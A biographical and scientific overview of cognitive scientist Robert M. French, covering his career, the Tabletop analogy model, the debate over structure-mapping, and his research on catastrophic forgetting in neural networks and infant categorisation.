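# Robert M. French: career and main lines of research, from Hofstadter's group to the CNRS in Dijon

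## Who is Robert French, and how did his career run?

Robert M. French is an American cognitive scientist and an emeritus research director of the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. He works at LEAD, a laboratory in Dijon for the study of learning and development. He trained as a mathematician and worked as a translator in Paris for nearly ten years before he took up computer science, and he has spent most of his research career among psychologists. He is best known for Tabletop, a program that makes analogies between objects on a table; for a long series of papers on why neural networks forget what they have learned when they learn something new; and for his arguments, from 1988 on, about what the Turing test can measure.

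Tabletop is a computer model of cognition, a program that carries out a mental task the way its author thinks people do. The author of such a model wants it to give right answers, but also to have difficulty with the same problems people do and make the same mistakes, since these similarities are some evidence, though not proof, that the program and the mind work alike.

A connectionist network is an artificial neural network used to model mental processes. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal of its own. The network learns through small changes to the weights that bring its output closer to the correct one. Most such networks store each fact across many connections and use the same weights for everything they have learned.

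The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator converses in text with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell them apart. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot.

### Mathematics, then Paris

French earned a B.S. in mathematics at Miami University in Ohio in three years (1969–72), then an M.A. in mathematics at Indiana University (1972–74), where he also worked as a teaching assistant. He taught for a few months at Hanover College, a small college in Indiana, then gave up mathematics and left the United States. His curriculum vitae of 9 January 2023 lists him as a freelance translator and interpreter in Paris from January 1976 to August 1985 (French, 2023).

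His most important job in those years was translating *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into French with a colleague, Jacqueline Henry. In the book, which was published in 1979 and won a Pulitzer Prize, Douglas Hofstadter uses logic, art and music to explore how a mind could arise from parts that mean nothing by themselves. It is exceptionally hard to translate because much of it consists of puns, acrostics and dialogues whose form mirrors their content, including one that reads almost the same from the last line to the first. Hofstadter annotated the whole text for his translators, but they still had many problems to solve. For example, one of the main characters is a male Tortoise, but the French noun *tortue* is feminine. Hofstadter accepted the translators' suggestion to make the character female, as Madame Tortue.

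The subtitle was a smaller puzzle of the same sort, because the initials of "An Eternal Golden Braid" rearrange those of Gödel, Escher and Bach, and a literal French translation would lose them. French and Henry's subtitle, *les Brins d'une Guirlande Éternelle* (roughly, "the strands of an eternal garland"), keeps the initials, in the order B, G, E, and the image of things twined together.

InterEditions published the translation in 1985. French and Henry (1988) discussed the book's wordplay in *La traduction en français des jeux linguistiques de Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which appeared in the translation journal *Meta*. Henry, who translates from English and Italian, published a book on translating puns in 2003. *Mots à maux*, a review of that book in TransLittérature, cites the Hofstadter translation as evidence of how many puns she had already dealt with.

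French liked such puzzles himself. In July 1985 *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*, published his article on pangrams and anagrams. Two more followed in 1987, one on a program that generates random text and one on the Banach–Tarski theorem, according to which a solid ball can in principle be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size.

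### A Michigan doctorate from an Indiana group

In August 1985, the same year the translation came out, French enrolled as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, where Hofstadter was then teaching. The timing suggests that he went there because of the book.

Accounts of French's doctorate mention two universities because his supervisor, Hofstadter, moved. Hofstadter taught computer science at Indiana University from 1977 to 1984, was professor of psychology at Michigan from 1984 to 1988, and then returned to Indiana, according to the biographical entry *Hofstadter, Douglas (Richard)*. There he directed the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, which he had founded, according to Indiana University Bloomington's *People at the CRCC*. French was therefore at the same university as his supervisor for three years and formally at a different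 one for more than three. He remained a Michigan student and research assistant to the end and received his degree from Michigan, but the paper on Tabletop that he and Hofstadter published in 1991 lists the Indiana centre's address, so at least the later part of the research belongs to the Indiana group as well.

He defended his dissertation, *Tabletop: An Emergent, Stochastic Computer Model of Analogy-Making*, on 3 December 1991, and Michigan awarded him the Ph.D. in May 1992. Hofstadter co-chaired the committee with John Holland, the Michigan computer scientist best known for genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. The other members were the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Arthur Burks, John Laird and Steve Lytinen. Dennett later wrote the foreword to *The Subtlety of Sameness*, French's book on Tabletop (MIT Press, 1995), and French still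 named him as a referee in 2023.

French had published on all three of his main subjects by the time he defended his thesis. He gave a conference paper on hard questions for the Turing test in 1988 and followed it with an article in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1990. The proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 1991 meeting in Chicago included two of his papers, one with Hofstadter on Tabletop and one of his own on forgetting in connectionist networks. His later work mostly developed these subjects, with one large addition, the study of how infants learn.

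### Liège and Dijon

French then spent April to August 1992 as a postdoctoral fellow at Hofstadter's centre in Indiana, followed by two academic years as visiting assistant professor of computer science at Willamette University in Salem, Oregon. In September 1994 he moved to the University of Wisconsin in Madison, with a postdoctoral fellowship in psychology and a lectureship in cognitive science in the department of educational psychology. He also changed fields that year. His earlier posts had been in mathematics, computer science or at Hofstadter's centre, and his next employer was a psychology department.

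French worked at the University of Liège in Belgium from May 1995 to September 2004. He started as a research scientist, became associate professor of quantitative psychology and cognitive science in May 1998, and was full professor from January 2001. He went there to teach statistics, according to LEAD's *Fiche de French Robert M*.

In October 2004 the CNRS appointed French research director, and he moved to LEAD, which the CNRS runs jointly with the university in Dijon. A *directeur de recherche* is a senior researcher, roughly equal in rank to a full professor, and need not direct a laboratory. French held the post until March 2019 and has been emeritus since.

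Most of his papers from Dijon list the university as the University of Burgundy. A new institution, Université Bourgogne Europe, replaced it on 1 January 2025 under the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Décret no 2024-1157 du 4 décembre 2024* (2024).

French has continued to work since 2019. In *A Recurrent Connectionist Model of Melody Perception*, Defays, French and Tillmann (2023) examined whether a network that French and others had built to explain how infants pick words out of continuous speech could also account for how people hear tunes. Daniel Defays was an old colleague from Liège, and he and French had written a textbook chapter on artificial intelligence and psychology in 1999. French has also kept up his earlier involvement in translation, as technical collaborator on the 2021 French edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* by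 Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her dissertation under Hofstadter. In June 2023 he gave a public lecture for MIAI, an artificial intelligence institute in Grenoble, on what he called the "hard problem" of the field (MIAI, 2023).

### Collaborators and students

French did much of his modelling with experimental psychologists, who could provide data for him to model and could test the models' predictions. His longest such partnership was with Denis Mareschal, a developmental psychologist then at the University of Exeter and soon after at Birkbeck College in London. It began in 1996 with a small Belgian–British grant to study whether forgetting in neural networks might bear on how infants acquire concepts. The European Commission provided larger grants. From 1999 French coordinated a network on learning and forgetting in natural and artificial systems, with Mareschal as co-coordinator. The network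 had five partners in Britain, France and Belgium and a budget of 980,000 euros.

In 2005 they exchanged roles for a three-year project called *From Associations to Rules in the Development of Concepts*. It studied how a learner gets from noticing that things go together to applying a rule. French reports funding of 1.3 million euros, while LEAD reports 1.2 million.

His other main European partner was Boicho Kokinov, who built models of analogy-making at the New Bulgarian University in Sofia. French had lectured at the summer school there in 1994 and 1995, and in 2003 the two wrote an encyclopedia article on computer models of analogy. Kokinov then led *Humans: The Analogy-Making Species*, a 1.8-million-euro project with nine partners, with French as co-coordinator. In Dijon, French worked on children's analogies with the psychologist Jean-Pierre Thibaut.

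French lists six doctoral students, supervised alone or jointly, and six postdoctoral researchers. Several of them were repeatedly his coauthors. Martial Mermillod, a doctoral student at Liège, worked on the infant models, and Maud Jacquet, also at Liège, on bilingual memory. Yannick Glady and Milena Vezneva wrote their dissertations in Dijon on analogical reasoning and its development. Among the postdoctoral researchers, Rosemary Cowell worked with him to build a network in which rules emerge during category learning, and Caspar Addyman worked with him and Mareschal on how people segment sequences and judge the passing of time.

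From 2000 to 2010 French was an associate editor of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a journal of short reviews for readers across the field. He also wrote reviews for it on catastrophic forgetting (1999), the Turing test (2000), models of analogy-making (2002) and, with Jacquet, bilingual memory (2004). He sat on grant panels for the European Commission over two decades, most recently in 2022 for the European Research Council's awards to younger scientists.

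### Bilinguals, babies and neutrons

Bilingual memory was the largest of his side interests, and a natural one for a former interpreter. A bilingual person might keep two separate stores of words, or a single store in which words from both languages compete. At Wisconsin and then Liège, French and C. Ohnesorge studied this question using words with the same spelling but unrelated meanings in two languages, such as *pain*, which means bread in French. They interpreted their results as supporting an interactive-activation model, a network in which units for letters and words excite or inhibit one another.

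He also modelled evolution. In 1994 he and A. Messinger simulated the Baldwin effect, the idea that what animals learn in their lifetimes can steer genetic change. He later simulated the evolution of sex. Biologists have long debated why so many species reproduce sexually despite the disadvantages. In a 2010 paper, French proposed the "Red Tooth Hypothesis", that part of the answer lies in the contest between predators and prey, especially in the unpredictable dodging by which prey escape.

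French's work on babies' faces tested a 1995 report by Christenfeld and Hill that one-year-olds look more like their fathers than their mothers. The finding had an appealing evolutionary explanation, that a father who sees himself in a child has more reason to care for it. Serge Brédart and French looked for the effect and did not find it. The title of their 1999 article in *Evolution and Human Behavior* described the result as "a failure to replicate". A conference paper the next year, with two more co-authors, used the stronger word "refuting". The earlier description is safer, because a failed replication does not by itself settle the question.

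In the last years before his retirement, French worked with the French Atomic Energy Commission on detecting dangerous materials. Instruments that detect nuclear material have to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Both produce a flash of light in a scintillator, a liquid or plastic that glows when radiation strikes it, but the flashes differ slightly in shape. French, M. Thévenin and two colleagues published a method for separating them in 2017, and French and Thévenin applied for a patent in April of that year. A second patent application, in May 2018, covered a way of recognising a compound within a mixture, and a related 2021 paper dealt with identifying toxic substances from the infrared light they absorb. France's anti-doping agency paid 30,000 euros for a similar project on banned drugs. The Commission also invited French to give a less technical talk at its Saclay site in September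 2019, titled "Is the Dreaded Singularity really right around the corner?"

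## How does Tabletop make analogies, and what did it show?

French wrote Tabletop for his doctorate to see how an approach that Hofstadter's group had already applied to strings of letters would work on a new kind of problem. The problem is a game in which two people, Henry and Eliza, sit facing each other across a small table with cups, glasses, plates and cutlery on it. Henry touches an object and says "Do this!", and Eliza has to do "the same thing" from her side. The program plays Eliza. There is no single correct answer. She can always take Henry literally and touch the same object, but people often prefer one that plays the same part on their own side of the table.

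The table is a microdomain, a small artificial world built for studying a mental ability in isolation. French and Hofstadter (1991) argued in *Tabletop* that the mechanisms people use in this game are of the same kind and complexity as those behind any real-world analogy. Critics later questioned this claim.

### Three tables

Suppose Henry touches a cup in one corner of the table. A glass is directly opposite it, on Eliza's side, and another cup is in the diagonally opposite corner. Eliza will probably touch the other cup, because it belongs to the same category and because people tend to look for the counterpart of a corner object in the diagonal corner.

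If similar groups of objects are then added around Henry's cup and around the glass, Eliza becomes much more likely to touch the glass. It has the same place in its group as Henry's cup has in its own, and a glass is quite like a cup anyway. The other cup now seems isolated, although it has not moved.

If a salt shaker replaces the glass, the groups still match, but a salt shaker is so unlike a cup that Eliza will probably go back to the isolated cup. A saucer would be harder, because cups and saucers belong to different categories but people use them together.

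French and Hofstadter call these influences "pressures". A programmer can list some in advance, such as category and size. Others, such as the influence of two matching groups, arise only once Eliza has noticed the groups. She cannot consider every possible group, since a dozen objects allow hundreds. French and Hofstadter therefore wanted a program in which the relevant pressures would emerge as it examined the table, without a special mechanism for each.

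### How the program works

Tabletop has a permanent network of concepts such as "cup", called the Slipnet, and a Workspace in which it builds a description of the particular objects on the table in front of it. In the Slipnet, "cup" is close to "glass" and far from "salt shaker", but these distances change with the situation. The closer two concepts are at a given moment, the more likely the program is to treat examples of them, such as a particular cup and glass, as counterparts.

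Small programs called codelets inspect the table and build structures, each working on one small part without an overview of the whole. At the start of a run, the program has only the identity and position of the object Henry touched. Early codelets gather more information, for example by checking what is at a certain location or next to a certain object. To form a group, objects must pass increasingly demanding tests of whether they are close enough, both physically and in meaning, and a single failure ends the attempt. Other codelets build correspondences, which link an object or group to its proposed counterpart across the table. The codelets run one at a time, but the program mixes those for different tasks at random, so many structures develop more or less in parallel.

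The Slipnet and the codelets also influence each other. When the concept "group" is active, it sends out codelets to look for groups. If a codelet finds one, the concept becomes more active and sends out more codelets. As the codelets find fewer groups, fewer codelets go out, until the search stops. French and Hofstadter compare this to picking apples. A person starts with the apples in plain sight, then looks in less likely places, and eventually gives up without being certain that the tree is bare. Tabletop can miss a group in the same way. French and Hofstadter accepted this because an exhaustive search, though feasible on a small table, would be hopeless in most real situations.

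Tabletop makes nearly all its choices at random, weighting the options in proportion to their estimated values. If one action has an estimated value of 60 and another has 40, Tabletop takes the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, whereas a conventional search program always takes the first. Tabletop chooses this way because an unpromising start sometimes leads to a very good analogy that a program would never find if it always followed the best-looking path.

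Rival structures compete, and the program often dismantles the weaker one. It also keeps a running total, called the structure value, of the strength of everything it has built. The program is under pressure both to raise this total and to finish in reasonable time. The analogy is a set of compatible correspondences, and it determines which object Eliza touches.

Most of this came from Copycat, the letter-string program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, which already had a Slipnet, a Workspace, codelets and weighted random choice. A typical Copycat problem is to work out what *kji* changes to if *abc* changes to *abd*. One answer is *kjj*, which again replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Another is *lji*, which changes the first letter instead because *kji* runs backwards.

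It also had a "computational temperature", which French kept. The temperature influences how readily one concept can stand in for another. It starts high and falls as the program arrives at a description whose parts fit together. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, which triggers codelets that take the old description apart so the program can build a new one.

French mainly added the table itself. Objects had positions in space, two people looked at them from opposite sides, and some objects belonged together because people use them together. The answer was an object already on the table, whereas Copycat has to construct a new string. These changes made the problems look more like everyday life, though the objects were still symbols in a program.

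### Running it many times

Tabletop chooses at random, so a single run is weak evidence of how it generally behaves. For *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop* (1992), Hofstadter and French ran the program 50 times on each of a series of closely related problems and counted the answers.

One family, called Surround, is based on the three tables above. With nothing around the objects, Tabletop touched Eliza's glass 5% of the time and otherwise chose her cup. The figure rose to 45% with two spoons beside Henry's cup and two beside the glass, and to about 86% with larger matching groups. It fell to 10% when a plate replaced the glass in the middle of its group. These differences are much too large to be due to chance over 50 runs.

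Hofstadter and French then added distracting objects to the table with the larger groups, which more than doubled the number of possible correspondences. The answers and the average length of a run hardly changed, because the program mostly ignored objects in unlikely places. This gave some support to their claim that the method could handle larger problems, though even a crowded table is a very small domain.

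They also examined the 14% of runs in which Tabletop chose the lone cup despite the matching groups. Sometimes the program had failed to connect the groups. More rarely, it had connected them and then ignored the connection. Some subjects in a survey did the same, drawing lines that linked spoons to spoons, forks to forks and knives to knives, and then choosing the lone cup anyway.

In another family, called Blockage, Henry's cup faces a glass, which is the natural answer. Extra glasses on the table then give that glass a better partner than Henry's cup. If Eliza's glass already corresponds to one of Henry's glasses, it cannot also correspond to his cup, and she is left with the literal answer of touching Henry's own cup. French and Hofstadter had given three of these problems to 31 people, so a direct comparison is possible:

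| Objects on the table | Tabletop touches Henry's cup | People touch Henry's cup |
|---|---|---|
| Henry's cup facing a glass | 0% | 33% |
| The same, with one glass added on Henry's side | 12% | 40% |
| Henry's cup, with two glasses on each side of the table | 78% | 66% |

The order is the same for the program and for people, and Hofstadter and French judged the match good "on a qualitative level". The numbers are not very close, though. On the simplest table, a third of the people took Henry literally, which Tabletop never did. The program's preference then shifted by 78 percentage points, while people's shifted by 33. The human figures are also rough, since the difference between 33% and 40% amounts to about two people.

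Hofstadter and French were especially interested in cases where the most frequent answer was not the one with the highest structure value. On the table with one added glass, Tabletop rarely touched Henry's cup, but when it did, the structure value was 30% higher and the run took about 50% longer. They considered this realistic because people also find deep answers less often and more slowly than obvious ones. But the structure value is the program's own score, so this shows only that Tabletop sometimes finds answers that are better by that measure. Testing the claim further would require asking people which answers they consider deeper.

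Some of Tabletop's resemblance to people was also built in. Hofstadter and French gave the program its preference for the diagonally opposite corner because people have that preference, so its appearance in Tabletop's answers is not much of an achievement. The designers also supplied the concepts in the Slipnet. Burns (1995), reviewing *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a collection of work by Hofstadter's group, noted that critics could object to the codelets for a similar reason, since the designer writes those in advance too. But nobody specified in advance how the pressures would combine on a particular table, and the families of problems are most informative about this.

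In *The Subtlety of Sameness*, French (1995) extended the tests to thousands of runs on several dozen related problems. The book's main claim about these runs is that many small random choices can add up to stable overall behaviour. The 1992 results already support this. Any single run of Tabletop is unpredictable, but the program's preferences over 50 runs change in sensible ways when someone moves a spoon or swaps a glass for a plate.

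### Can a program describe a situation first and compare it afterwards?

Tabletop was also meant to support a more general argument by Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) that artificial intelligence had neglected high-level perception, the stage at which concepts come into play. Most programs started from descriptions that a person had written. They claimed that this left out the hardest part, and that one could not defend such programs by imagining a separate module to supply the descriptions, because perception "cannot be separated from other cognitive processes even in principle".

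One of their main targets was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner. SME takes two sets of statements, for example about the solar system and about the atom. It pairs statements that contain the same relation, such as one thing revolving around another, and discards inconsistent pairings so that each item has at most one partner. It then selects the interpretation that matches the largest connected system of relations. Finally, where one set lacks a statement that the other has, SME carries it over as a guess.

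The objection is that a person who knows which statements to write may already have seen much of the analogy. Desai (1997) gave examples in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*. A description of life that suits "Life is a journey" will probably not suit "Life is like a box of chocolates". To compare the flow of heat with the flow of water, SME needs heat to be described as a thing that passes from the coffee to the ice cube. In "Coffee is like a drug", heat is just a property of coffee, which the program should ignore.

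Desai was answering a suggestion that SME explains how people understand an analogy they are given, while Copycat explains how they discover one. He replied that understanding a given analogy also requires picking out the relevant facts.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) wrote the main reply, *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agreed that comparing two things can change how people see them. In one experiment they cite, people looked at an ambiguous figure with a hand that might have three or four prongs, and said it had as many as the figure they compared it with. But they denied that this makes perception and comparison a single process. Physiologists learn a lot by studying the lungs and the circulation separately, even though the two depend on each other completely. A program can also alternate between describing and comparing, using the result of each comparison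 to improve a partial description before comparing again.

They already had a program that worked like this, Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, which included SME as a component. PHINEAS had no theory of heat when it was given a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water. It searched its stored examples, found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to match the two. From this match it constructed a new process equivalent to heat flow. It then used background knowledge and further comparisons to identify what could serve as a path for the flow, and tested the finished theory against the original observation. Chalmers and colleagues had not discussed PHINEAS, although a paper they cited described it.

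In their reply, Forbus and colleagues also turned the charge of hand-coding against Copycat. Its designers decided in advance which concepts could stand in for each other and how easily, which Forbus and colleagues called "hand-tailoring of inputs to achieve particular results". Copycat could not match the order of letters in the alphabet with the order of planets from the sun unless someone first linked the two orderings in its Slipnet. SME could match them if it had a suitable description of each. Forbus and colleagues considered such comparisons between distant subjects the most important creative use of analogy.

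They also complained that Copycat could not retrieve an earlier situation from memory, since it was always given both sides of the analogy, and that it learned nothing from the analogies it made. Forbus and colleagues said that Tabletop relied just as heavily on knowledge of one small domain. They praised French for testing people on his tables, but saw no reason yet to assume that the results would apply elsewhere.

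The reply is convincing against the claim that separation is impossible in principle. PHINEAS is a counterexample, and Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat distinguished the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them. Hofstadter and French had also conceded in 1992 that Tabletop's input was like the output of an earlier module that had already done the lower-level seeing. Their experiments in the 1991 and 1992 papers did not test the claim, because none used a version of Tabletop that finished describing the table before looking for correspondences. The experiments therefore did not show that such a version would do worse.

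A more modest version of the thesis survives, and Forbus and colleagues accepted it: a program must be able to revise its description while making the comparison. They also admitted that the objection about hand-written descriptions was fair for some of SME's examples. PHINEAS is a better answer to that objection, but it too started from a description in terms that suited its theories of physics.

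French was more conciliatory by 2002, when he reviewed some 35 years of analogy programs. He called the theory behind SME the most influential work in the field and thanked Gentner for her comments on a draft. He still doubted that SME could cope with less convenient descriptions. For example, he wondered what it would infer about the atom if its input also included the gravity between the nucleus and the electron. His list of unsolved problems began with how programs should settle on the right description for the context, but it also included learning and retrieval from long-term memory, the two gaps that Forbus and colleagues had pointed out.

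An anecdote in the review shows why those gaps matter. In 1973, in a European bathroom for the first time, French matched the sink, bathtub and towel rack with those of an American bathroom. He concluded that the remaining porcelain object, a bidet with a drain and two taps, must be the toilet. To make this mistake, he had to remember another bathroom and draw an inference from it, and Tabletop could do neither.

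### Watching people's eyes in Dijon

Tabletop and its rivals also differ in the order in which they compare things. In Dijon, French studied this order in people. With Jean-Pierre Thibaut, Yannick Glady and others, he recorded where people looked while they solved analogies such as "bird is to nest as dog is to what?" Psychologists label the terms A, B, C and T, where T is the target, the correct answer among several options. The wrong options are called distractors, and some are related in meaning to C.

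If people work like SME, they should start by matching A with C (bird with dog) and then look back and forth between B (nest) and the target. Other models first find the relation between A and B ("lives in") and then apply it to C, so people who work this way should start by looking back and forth between bird and nest. Tabletop and Copycat predict no fixed order, because what they examine next depends on what they happen to have found.

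Thibaut, French and colleagues (2011) compared adults with children aged 5 and 8. The adults started with A and B. The children spread their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on C and the options, and spent less time than adults on A and B. Thibaut and French (2016) added 13-year-olds and divided each trial into three equal periods to see how the search developed. Adults again mostly started with A and B and, towards the end, looked back at them from the options, apparently to check their answer. Children organised their search around C. The researchers proposed that they did this because they found it hard to put aside the question "what goes with C?" long enough to study A and B. Neither group looked much between A and C or between B and the target, which is evidence against the order SME suggests.

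Thibaut, Glady and French (2022), in *Understanding the What and When of Analogical Reasoning Across Analogy Formats*, then asked whether adults keep to the same strategy when the problems change. In two experiments, they varied the difficulty and format of the problems. Some had the form "A is to B as C is to what?", while others used a pair of scenes, such as a dog chasing a cat and a girl chasing a boy. In the scene problems, participants had to find who played the same role in both scenes. The researchers measured how long people looked at each item and how often their eyes jumped between items. They also trained a machine-learning classifier to find which jumps best distinguished correct answers from errors, and simple problems from complex ones.

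The adults generally organised their search around the relation in the first pair or scene, then applied that relation to the second, adjusting for each kind of problem. More surprisingly, they kept looking at distractors throughout the trial, including, at some levels of difficulty, distractors unrelated in meaning to the problem. Thibaut and colleagues concluded that no existing model gave a fully accurate account of the order in which people search.

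The results only partly fit Tabletop. Its design does not predict the adults' fairly regular starting point. Their glances at unrelated objects fit better, since Tabletop's temperature rises when nothing matches and its search then spreads to less likely places. The comparison can only be loose, because Tabletop can play its game with cups and spoons but cannot attempt the problems that the people in Dijon were solving.

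## What did he find about forgetting and learning in neural networks?

Tabletop learns nothing from the games it plays, so French used connectionist networks to study learning. He was first interested in how badly they forget. People who learn something new usually lose earlier knowledge only gradually, if at all, but a standard network can lose everything it had learned after a few rounds of training on new material.

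### Why new learning destroys old

Neural networks can forget old examples when they learn new ones because both are stored in the same weights. If a trained network is then trained only on new examples, each step reduces the error on those, and nothing keeps the weights at values that work for the old ones. A weight might move from 0.8 to −0.3, and a few such changes can cause errors on many old examples at once. This is called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Training on the old examples along with the new ones prevents it, but people can remember things without constantly reviewing them.

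In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), French credited Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) and Roger Ratcliff (1990) with drawing attention to catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, and then the 17 equivalent sums with two. Within five rounds of training on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. The score was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15. People forgot much more gradually in a 1959 experiment in which they learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives.

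### Keeping memories apart

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), French traced catastrophic forgetting to the hidden layer, the units between input and output. A network represents each input as a pattern of activity across these units, and in a standard network most units take part in most patterns. French argued that the more two patterns overlap, the more they interfere with each other.

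A look-up table avoids forgetting by storing each item in its own place, but it cannot produce an output for an input it has not stored. A network can generalise to new inputs because its patterns overlap. French therefore wanted "semi-distributed" representations, in which each item uses only a few units and shares some of them with other items.

He measured the activation overlap between two items by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging these values. If the items produce the patterns (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.7), the smaller values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, so the overlap is 1.3 divided by 3, or about 0.43.

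To reduce the overlap, French proposed "activation sharpening", which raises the activation of the most active hidden units and lowers that of the rest. With a sharpening factor α, the rule is:

- for the most active unit or units, new activation = old + α(1 − old)
- for all the others, new activation = old − α × old

If α is 0.5 and the rule sharpens one unit in each pattern, the patterns become (0.85, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25, 0.85). The overlap falls to 0.65 divided by 3, or about 0.22.

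French used a gentler factor of 0.2 and applied the rule on every training cycle. The algorithm treats the difference between the original and sharpened activations as an error, adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer to reduce it, and then runs an ordinary training step. Sharpening protects old items because the standard learning rule makes only small changes to the weights of nearly inactive units, so new learning mainly damages old items that depend on the same highly active units.

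To test the method, French trained a network with eight hidden units on 11 associations, taught it one more, and then measured how many cycles it needed to relearn one of the original 11. These are averages over 20 runs, each of which he stopped at 500 cycles if necessary:

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard network) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
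| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every item its own combination. With eight units, there are only eight ways to choose one but 28 ways to choose two, so 11 items require two. Sharpening two units also worked best in the test. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one very small network. The test also measured relearning, which is easier than remembering. When French first retested an old association, the network did very badly.

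He expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise, because less information would pass through the hidden layer. By 1999 he had also reported that the method did not work when there were too many patterns to learn. In some domains, sparse representations like these had made networks worse both at generalising and at telling items apart.

### Two networks and artificial memories

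Mixing old examples with new ones works only if the old examples are still available. In 1995, Anthony Robins found a method that does not need them. He fed random inputs into a trained network and recorded its outputs. Each input and its output form a "pseudopattern", a sample of the network's learned behaviour, even though the input was not part of its training. Training on a mixture of pseudopatterns and new examples keeps the network close to its old behaviour.

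In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997), French used this idea in a model of memory with two parts, one for new learning and one for long-term storage. When a new item arrives, the storage network produces pseudopatterns from random inputs. The learning network trains on these together with the new item until it has learned them all. Its weights then replace those of the storage network.

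In one test, the model learned about 20 members of the US Congress, one at a time. It had to identify each member as a Republican or a Democrat from their votes on 16 issues. After the last member, a standard network was right about 40% of the time, while answering "Democrat" for everybody would have scored 50%. The model scored 65% with five pseudopatterns for each new item, and 85% with 50. It also forgot more gradually than the standard network, which is closer to how people forget.

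The division into two parts followed a 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. They proposed that the hippocampus learns new things quickly and then trains the neocortex slowly, which protects what the neocortex already knows. French thought this was basically right but that slow training was not enough to protect old knowledge. He trained a network to reproduce 12 patterns and then taught it two conflicting ones at very low learning rates. However slowly it learned, it never got more than one of the original 12 right afterwards. He had chosen the two new patterns to do as much damage as possible, so the experiment shows only that slow learning can fail.

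French acknowledged that it is hard to imagine a brain copying all the weights from one network to another, so he tried a version that used pseudopatterns to transfer information in both directions. It first learned to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, then 20 very similar ones with the opposite answers. Afterwards, it still classified 78% of the first set correctly, compared with 49% for a standard network.

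As French increased the number of pseudopatterns, the hidden-layer patterns unexpectedly became more compact, much as they had under activation sharpening, although this model had no sharpening rule. He suggested that a similar process in the brain might help explain why people's categories become more rigid with age, but he had no direct evidence for this.

The model did not solve the opposite problem, "catastrophic remembering". A network can classify a pattern as familiar or new by how well it reproduces that pattern. If it learns so many patterns that it can reproduce anything, it will classify everything as familiar.

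Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset independently developed a similar pair of networks in 1997, and French later worked with them on learning sequences. In his 1999 review, French concluded that two separate, constantly interacting areas were a possible solution to catastrophic forgetting, though not necessarily the only one. He left open whether the brain produces anything like pseudopatterns, perhaps during sleep.

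In the review, French also asked whether some animals forget catastrophically. In research by André Ferrara at Liège, rats learned that food would come after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, as if learning the shorter interval had erased the longer one. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. French noted that a simple network would behave almost the same way.

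### Why a cat can pass for a dog

French also tested the 1997 model on measurements of cats and dogs taken from photographs used in infant research. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Rosenkrantz had reported a puzzling result with these pictures in 1993. They showed 12 cats to infants aged 3 to 4 months, then a new cat next to a dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, as infants do with unfamiliar things. But infants who had first seen 12 dogs showed no preference between a new dog and a cat. The infants seemed to have formed a category of cats that excluded dogs, but a category of dogs that included cats.

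Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, explained this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The input was ten measurements of each animal, such as ear length and nose width. With only eight hidden units, the network had to compress these measurements. It then reproduced a new animal's measurements well if the animal resembled those in training, and badly otherwise. The researchers used the size of the error to represent how long an infant would look at the animal.

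The networks showed the same asymmetry as the infants because the dogs in the pictures varied more than the cats, and the cats' measurements mostly lay within the dogs' range. On a scale from 0 to 1, nose width averaged 0.53 for dogs (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.24 for cats (standard deviation 0.07). Half the cats were within two standard deviations of the dogs' averages on all ten measurements, but only two of the 18 dogs were that close to the cats' averages.

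The networks showed the same asymmetry after mixed training, even though seeing some dogs among the cats might be expected to help infants separate the two. Mareschal and colleagues tested this prediction on 48 infants. Those who had seen eight cats and four dogs spent 58% of their looking time on a new dog rather than a new cat. Those who had seen eight dogs and four cats spent 48% on the new cat, which is not reliably different from an even split.

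In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* (2004), French, Mareschal, Martial Mermillod and Quinn ran a stronger test by changing the pictures. They chose dogs that looked alike and cats that varied widely, and slightly altered some of the pictures, so that the dogs now lay within the cats' range. The model predicted that the asymmetry would reverse. For another experiment, they chose cats and dogs whose measurements barely overlapped, and the model predicted no asymmetry. Each experiment had 24 infants. Half saw pictures of 12 cats and half saw pictures of 12 dogs, two at a time for 15 seconds. All of the infants then saw a new cat next to a new dog.

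| Pictures | Looking time on the new dog, after cats | Looking time on the new cat, after dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs within the cats' range | 56.1% | 72.7% |
| Little overlap | 61.3% | 63.0% |

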